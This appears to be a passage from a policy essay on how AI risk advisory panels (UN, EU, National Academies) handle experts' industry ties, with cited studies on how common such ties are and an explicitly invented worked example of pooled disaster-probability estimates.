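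The report lists contributors' affiliations, which show who works for a university and who works for a company, but not a professor's shares, consulting fees or company grants. Government nominations help include perspectives from different countries. They are less useful for balancing scientific opinion, because each government chooses its nominee without knowing what the other nominees think.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel. These roles need not involve a financial conflict, and few people have comparable experience of leading international assessments of AI. But if the UN panel relies on the International AI Safety Report, Bengio will be assessing work that he led. The UN could have someone else lead the assessment of that report, just as journals do not ask authors to referee their own papers. Having members in common also makes agreement between the three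 bodies weaker confirmation of their findings.

Organisers of expert elicitations have another option, because they collect separate estimates that they can group. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks several hundred experts to forecast the progress and effects of AI. It groups them into computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. It also surveys "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. Comparing the industry group with the others helps check whether employees of AI companies make different forecasts.

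A split by profession differs from a split by industry tie, because some academics have company funding. Suppose an organiser asks 40 academics, half of them with company funding, and 20 company employees to estimate the chance of some disaster. The funded academics give an average of 4 percent, the unfunded academics 10 percent, and the employees 4 percent. Splitting the answers by profession shows a gap of 3 percentage points (7 against 4 percent), while splitting them by industry tie shows a gap of 6 (10 against 4 percent).

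| How the organiser groups the answers | Averages (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| By employer | Academics 7, company employees 4 | 3 |
| By industry tie | No tie 10, any tie 4 | 6 |

Grouping participants by employer hides half of the difference, because it counts academics with company funding as independent. To find the full difference, the organiser would need to ask every participant about grants, consulting, shares and computing credits. She could then publish each group's average without naming anyone, which might encourage more candid answers than a public form would. Even the full difference would not show that the money had changed anyone's estimate, since companies may prefer to fund researchers who are already optimistic.

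### The UN and EU rules compared

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Financial, professional or personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence | Any interest that may compromise independence, impartiality or objectivity, or that people could reasonably think does so; includes close family |
| Exclusion | UN employees; no ban on employees of AI companies | People with a job or contract at an AI provider that could affect their independence |
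| Publicity | Members' biographies and donors' names; no declarations on the members' page in late September 2026 | Biographies and declarations of interest |
| Balance | At most two members per nationality or affiliation; balance of regions, genders and disciplines | At most three experts per country; four-fifths from the European Economic Area; balance of genders and expertise |
| Enforcement | Continuing duty to disclose; the resolution names no reviewer and no penalty | The AI Office must manage conflicts, and the Commission can dismiss experts |

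## Applying the rules where most experts have industry ties

How much a panel loses by excluding people with industry ties depends on how many experts have such ties. Recent studies support the claim that most AI experts do, but only for some definitions of an expert.

### How common industry ties are

If "experts" means the people who build the most advanced AI systems, nearly all of them work for companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6 percent). Universities produced one, and five came from collaborations between universities and companies. These figures count models rather than people, but they leave little doubt that people learn to train frontier systems at companies.

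By contrast, industry is in the minority if the experts are the people who publish AI research. Universities produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5 percent, although the companies' share was about a quarter in the United States. Companies alone produced six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Google contributed to seven, counting joint papers.

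Counting only industry employees misses experts who work with companies but are not employed by them. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked author affiliations on 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. They found an industry author on 27.65 percent of the papers, and on more than a third in 2024. Only 2.68 percent came from industry alone, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had one from elsewhere. If four academics write a paper with one Google engineer, an employee count includes only the engineer, even though the academics also have a working relationship with Google.

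Direct funding looks less common. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the funding records of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent of papers acknowledged company money, while public and non-profit funders supported 51 percent. The company figure is a lower bound because it counts only funding that authors acknowledged. The data also end before much of the recent AI boom.

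An older study by Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) found a much higher figure. According to Gnewuch and Ruas's summary, 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. That study counted any financial tie an author had, whereas Gnewuch and Ruas counted only money for the paper itself. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) also documented industry's growing presence in AI research.

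The best recent figures on AI safety research come from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies produced 383 of them, about a third. The researchers chose the 11 institutions, so this figure does not measure industry's share of the whole field. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities, so an organiser who recruited the most-cited authors would invite many company employees.

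The number of potential members outside these institutions is probably growing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the conferences it tracked, a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. It is unclear how many of the new authors have industry ties. In the related field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that company labs took part in many collaborations, but that the first author more often came from a university.

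*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 1,210 authors and found that industry ties came more often from collaboration and funding than from past or present jobs. Authors with three or more papers in the journals it covered were likely to have a tie they should disclose, and those with six or more almost always did. If AI safety is similar, a panel that invites the best-known academics will recruit mostly people with ties, even though most academics have none.

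Most AI experts have industry ties if "expert" means someone who builds frontier systems, but not if it means anyone who publishes AI research and only jobs count as ties. Panels usually recruit prominent researchers, who fall between these groups, and none of these studies covers all of their grants, computing credits, shares and past jobs. A panel that surveys published evidence can probably find most of its members outside industry, but one that needs someone who has recently trained a frontier model will probably have to look within it.

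### Ties that are hard to classify

A panel that recommends safety rules for AI developers could directly and predictably affect their finances. Under National Academies policy, a developer's employee or paid consultant would plainly have a conflict of interest on such a panel. Several other ties common in AI are harder to judge.

An engineer left an AI developer two years ago but still owns $400,000 of its shares. She only has to disclose her old job, but the shares give her a conflict because they are a current financial interest far above the Academies' $15,000 threshold. In most industries she could sell them, but if the developer is a private company, she may have to wait until it permits a sale.

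In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed barring current employees and well-paid consultants from the UN panel's core committee but admitting former employees. They did not mention shares, though their ban on "significant indirect ties" ought to cover a holding of this size. A declaration form should have separate questions about equity and employment, because people can hold equity in a company for years after leaving it.

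Computing credits are harder to handle. If a developer gives a university laboratory $200,000 of free computing time, the Academies would presumably treat it as research support, so the laboratory's head would not ordinarily have to disclose it if it met the conditions for exempt grants. This seems too lenient when the credits pay for most of the laboratory's experiments, since its head may need the company to renew them. An advisory body would learn more by asking how much the credits are worth, when they expire and what share of the laboratory's computing they cover.

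Such questions need not be burdensome. The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, a reporting standard for studies that use language models, includes funding and other relationships among its core items. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives the full wording, which covers research money, free computing or model access, current and former affiliations, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors must report these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the research. The paper's own disclosure lists one author's job at a bank and about $70 of model access paid for by a public funder. An AI panel could adopt the checklist's wording almost unchanged.

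Early access to a model may involve no money. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that give academics access to frontier AI, discloses its author's access through one of those programmes and declares no competing financial interest. Both statements can be true, but a researcher who needs access for her next study has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval for publication. If access counts as research support, the Academies' exemption for such support has the strange result that an unpaid tester who accepts these terms has a conflict, while a colleague with an unrestricted $1 million grant from the same company, awarded on merit, does not.

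A confidentiality agreement can also prevent a member from telling the panel about a flaw she has seen. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) partly solves this for the EU panel. The member who leads a task can ask the AI Office to request information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. On a panel of 60, she would have to persuade 19 colleagues that the information was necessary without telling them what she knew. It would be simpler to ask the company, before her appointment, to let her discuss the tests with other members in confidence.

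The exemption for diversified investments can cover index funds with large holdings in AI companies. Suppose a professor has $500,000 in a fund with 30 percent of its money in companies that make or supply AI. If the panel's advice lowered the value of those companies by 2 percent, she would lose $3,000. She would lose the same amount if she directly owned $150,000 of their shares, which is ten times the Academies' floor. The exemption makes less sense when one industry dominates the market, but abolishing it could disqualify almost anyone with a pension. A panel could keep it for broad funds and remove it for funds that specialise in AI or technology.

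A foundation may pay for a professor's research while its main donor owns shares in an AI developer. If the foundation's own endowment includes such shares, the Academies would treat the grant as a conflict unless the foundation awarded it on merit and without restrictions. If only the donor owns them, the grant is probably not a conflict. The professor may not know whether the foundation owns any. It is also hard to predict how the tie would influence her, because a donor with shares in a developer may still fund research that calls for stricter rules. She should disclose the foundation's name and how much of her budget it provides. The panel's staff are better placed to ask the foundation about its investments and donors.

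Finally, a candidate may be employed by a group that campaigns on AI risk. An alarming report might bring the group more donations, but the effect is hard to predict, so the Academies would probably find no conflict. They would make her disclose the job because her employer has taken a public position on a central issue. The EU's ban would not apply to her, since it covers only ties to AI providers.

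This lighter treatment is easier to justify for an unpaid supporter than for an employee, who might find it awkward to tell her employer that she put the risk at 1 percent. Still, a costly safety rule would affect a developer's income far more predictably than a report would affect a charity's donations. A panel can reasonably admit the employee, but it should balance her views with others and not describe her as an expert without ties.

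### A panel that only states a probability

The Academies' test assumes that a panel's advice has foreseeable financial consequences. If a panel puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2040 at 9 percent and makes no recommendations, the consequences depend on how governments and investors respond to the figure. Under a literal reading of the test, even an AI developer's chief executive might have no conflict of interest.

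Staff can identify conflicts of interest better by considering what would happen if a regulator acted on the report, as the Academies did in their older guidelines. If a law required a licence for any AI model with an estimated chance of causing a disaster above 10 percent, raising the estimate from 9 to 11 percent would cost the developer as much as a recommendation to require a licence. Without such a law, one government might respond to the 9 percent estimate with a ban and another might do nothing.

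Staff have to apply the test before the panel has produced an estimate, so they cannot wait to see whether the estimate crosses a limit. They could ask the sponsor which decisions the estimate should inform. If it will be used to decide whether developers need a licence, the developers' employees have a conflict. If it is only for general information, the phrase "directly and predictably" gives little guidance. In that case, the panel could record every member's ties without deciding which are conflicts, and publish the estimates for each group of members.

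### An example with 24 experts

Suppose 24 candidates estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a specified disaster within ten years:

- Six employees of AI developers each say 4 percent.
- Four paid consultants to developers say 5 percent.
- Five academics with unrestricted company grants say 8 percent.
- Four staff of campaigning non-profits say 30 percent.
- Five people with no ties say 10 percent.

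The numbers are invented, and the direction of each group's estimate is an assumption. Members of a real group would also disagree with one another.

The organiser combines the answers with the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of

p / (1 − p)

so 10 percent becomes 1/9, or about 0.11. She multiplies the odds of all n experts, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For two experts who say 10 and 30 percent, this gives 17.9 percent, slightly less than their ordinary average of 20.

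| Experts included | Number | Geometric mean of odds (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24 | 8.4 | 8 |
| No employees or consultants (National Academies' test) | 14 | 13.0 | 10 |
| No employees, consultants or grant holders (strict reading of the EU rule) | 9 | 16.8 | 10 |
| Only people with no ties | 5 | 10.0 | 10 |

The second row assumes that the Academies' test applies to the panel and that staff make no exceptions. The third row assumes that officials treat a company grant as a contract that could affect the holder's independence.

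Under both rules, the pooled estimate is above the 10 percent given by the people with no ties. Neither rule excludes the campaigners, because they do not work for AI companies. Excluding employees and consultants raises the campaigners' share of the panel from 17 to 29 percent, and also excluding grant holders raises it to 44 percent. If the organiser excluded employees, consultants and campaigners but kept the grant holders, the pooled estimate would be 8.9 percent, close to the full panel's estimate.

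The median changes much less, from 8 to 10 percent, but it is not always so stable. If one person with no ties withdrew from the panel of nine, four members would say 10 percent and four would say 30, so the median would jump to 20 percent.

The five people with no ties are also an imperfect standard, because they may know less about the newest systems and there are few of them. If one changed her answer from 10 to 30 percent, their pooled estimate would rise to 12.7 percent, while the estimate for all 24 people would rise only from 8.4 to 8.8 percent.

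With different assumptions, the choice of rule could hardly matter. Developers' employees might be more worried than outsiders because they see systems before release. If the six employees said 20 percent instead of 4, the estimate would be 12.5 percent with everyone included and 13.0 percent without employees and consultants. The organiser cannot know in advance how much a rule will matter, which is a good reason to collect estimates from every group.

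### The case for strict exclusion

Supporters of strict exclusion can argue that AI panels have enough people to choose from. Universities produce most AI publications, safety research is growing quickly, and the EU filled 60 seats even though it barred employees of AI providers. Bosten and Kleinberg cite extensive evidence from medicine that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour those companies.

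Company employees might also influence which questions a panel asks. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses of AI, which is weak evidence that company researchers neglect these subjects more than academics do. The difference was clearer for ethics and bias, which only academics were studying by the end of the period.

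A panel can exclude experts with industry ties and still draw on companies' knowledge. The EU panel can hold public hearings with companies and other interested parties if at least three members ask for one. A company engineer can explain at a hearing how a safeguard works without voting on whether it is adequate. If a newspaper later reveals that she owns shares in the company, the panel's conclusions are less open to challenge than if she had helped write them.

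### The case for open inclusion

Hearings are useful only if the panel knows what to ask, and developers disclose less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models. Only the companies can see their records of how people use their systems, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. A developer's employee on the panel might notice that a proposed safeguard would fail in practice when nobody else had thought to ask, though she might need her employer's permission to explain why.

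Exclusion can also distort the panel's opinions, as the example of the 24 experts shows. People who have avoided every company tie may be unusual in other ways. Some have never worked on advanced systems, and others refuse company money because they already distrust the companies. A ban on employees keeps out employees who are alarmed by what they have seen at work. The evidence that ties change votes on medical panels is mixed, so the benefit of excluding people with ties is uncertain.

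The case for excluding experts with industry ties is strongest when a panel judges one company's product, because the financial stake is large and obvious and the regulator can demand information from the company. The strongest case for including them is in forecasting, where the organiser can separate company employees' estimates from everyone else's. For a broad assessment of research, it seems reasonable to include some experts with ties but keep them in the minority.

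### Rules that transfer well

Public declarations suit AI panels because they reveal ties without shrinking the pool of experts. But they may be harder to check than in medicine, where staff can look up the financial disclosures in candidates' papers. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for language-processing research does not require these disclosures, and they suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper. In social media research, authors with longer industry ties were not clearly more likely to declare them in any given paper. Panels therefore need to ask for the information themselves and publish it so that outsiders can spot omissions.

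Giving experts with industry ties limited roles would also work well for panels on AI risk. Morse and colleagues proposed a core committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government. Four working groups of similar size would prepare reports on particular subjects, and each could include up to three people with industry ties. A separate council of company representatives would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. The UN did not adopt this structure, which would have given the panel regular access to company knowledge while leaving the main report to people without current ties.

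The European Commission can restrict a member's role task by task. It considers possible conflicts when it assigns work, and it may give a task to a team of just three people. An expert with a tie to one developer could work on hiring software but not on that developer's new model. Restricting roles this way would be harder on a panel whose members all write one report.

Recorded exceptions can work if the panel describes precisely what expertise it lacks. "Knowledge of frontier AI" could justify appointing almost any employee of a large developer, whereas "experience of testing a model's safeguards before release" is specific enough for staff to look for someone outside the company first. The record should also show whom staff approached and which tasks the appointed member may do. If most members need an exception, the panel would be more honest if it said it accepts industry ties and then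 limited what those members can decide.

When each member gives a number, a panel can easily report results with and without the members who have industry ties. A panel that writes a consensus report can do something similar for disputed findings. If 12 of 20 members support a finding, for example, the panel could report that nine of the 12 have industry ties and that seven of the eight opponents do not. This would not show that the ties caused the disagreement, but a government would probably want to know about the split before relying on the finding.

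### Rules that transfer badly

Excluding every expert with industry ties is a poor general rule for AI panels because it applies the same standard to a broad forecast as to a decision about one product. It also requires someone to decide which ties count. A rule that counts every grant and computing credit may remove most of a panel's prominent academics, while one that counts only jobs and consulting contracts may let the panel describe itself as independent when many of its members rely on companies for their research.

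Confidential forms work only if outsiders trust the people who review them. That trust may be easier to earn at the IPCC because, as Hughes points out in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, most authors come from universities and government bodies and relatively few from companies. On an AI panel, the reviewers could easily have the same ties as the people they review. A scientist who relies on free computing time may not see why a colleague's computing credits are a problem.

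Slow selection would also be a problem. The IPCC produces its main assessments in cycles of five to eight years, and candidates for authorship usually go through a national contact, their government and the leaders of a working group. At the conferences that *Whose Safety?* tracked, the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025. A panel that spent those two years choosing its members could easily have overlooked people who had just entered the field. Members' ties also change quickly, since a professor can join a developer halfway through her term.

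The EU deals with this better than the IPCC. Its experts serve two years at a time and must keep their declarations up to date. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified candidates, so it can replace an expert without a new call for applications. This is safer than skipping the usual checks when a seat becomes vacant. Skipping them helped make the new US vaccine panel vulnerable in court.

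### What expert elicitation adds

An organiser of an expert elicitation does not have to decide at the start whose opinion counts. She can invite people from every group, record their ties and recalculate the result as often as she likes, including with different weights. If she gave each of the five groups in the example a fifth of the total weight, the pooled estimate would be 8.9 percent. The result would then depend on how she had defined the groups rather than on how many people from each group accepted the invitation.

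This freedom means an organiser could emphasise whichever figure she prefers, the 8.4 percent from all 24 experts or the 16.8 percent from the panel of nine. She should therefore announce which calculation will be the main one before she sees any estimates, and publish the alternatives beside it.

The organiser should also collect estimates before the experts talk to one another. If an employee persuades the others that a danger is remote, deleting her estimate afterwards will not remove her influence on theirs. Comparing estimates from before and after the discussion would show how much each group changed its estimates, but not whether it had good reasons. When a group has only one or two members, the organiser may need to merge it with another so that readers cannot work out who said what.

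Comparing estimates from experts with and without industry ties cannot reveal an error that both groups share. If every expert relies on safety tests that the developers ran themselves, both groups may give similar estimates, and all of them may be wrong.
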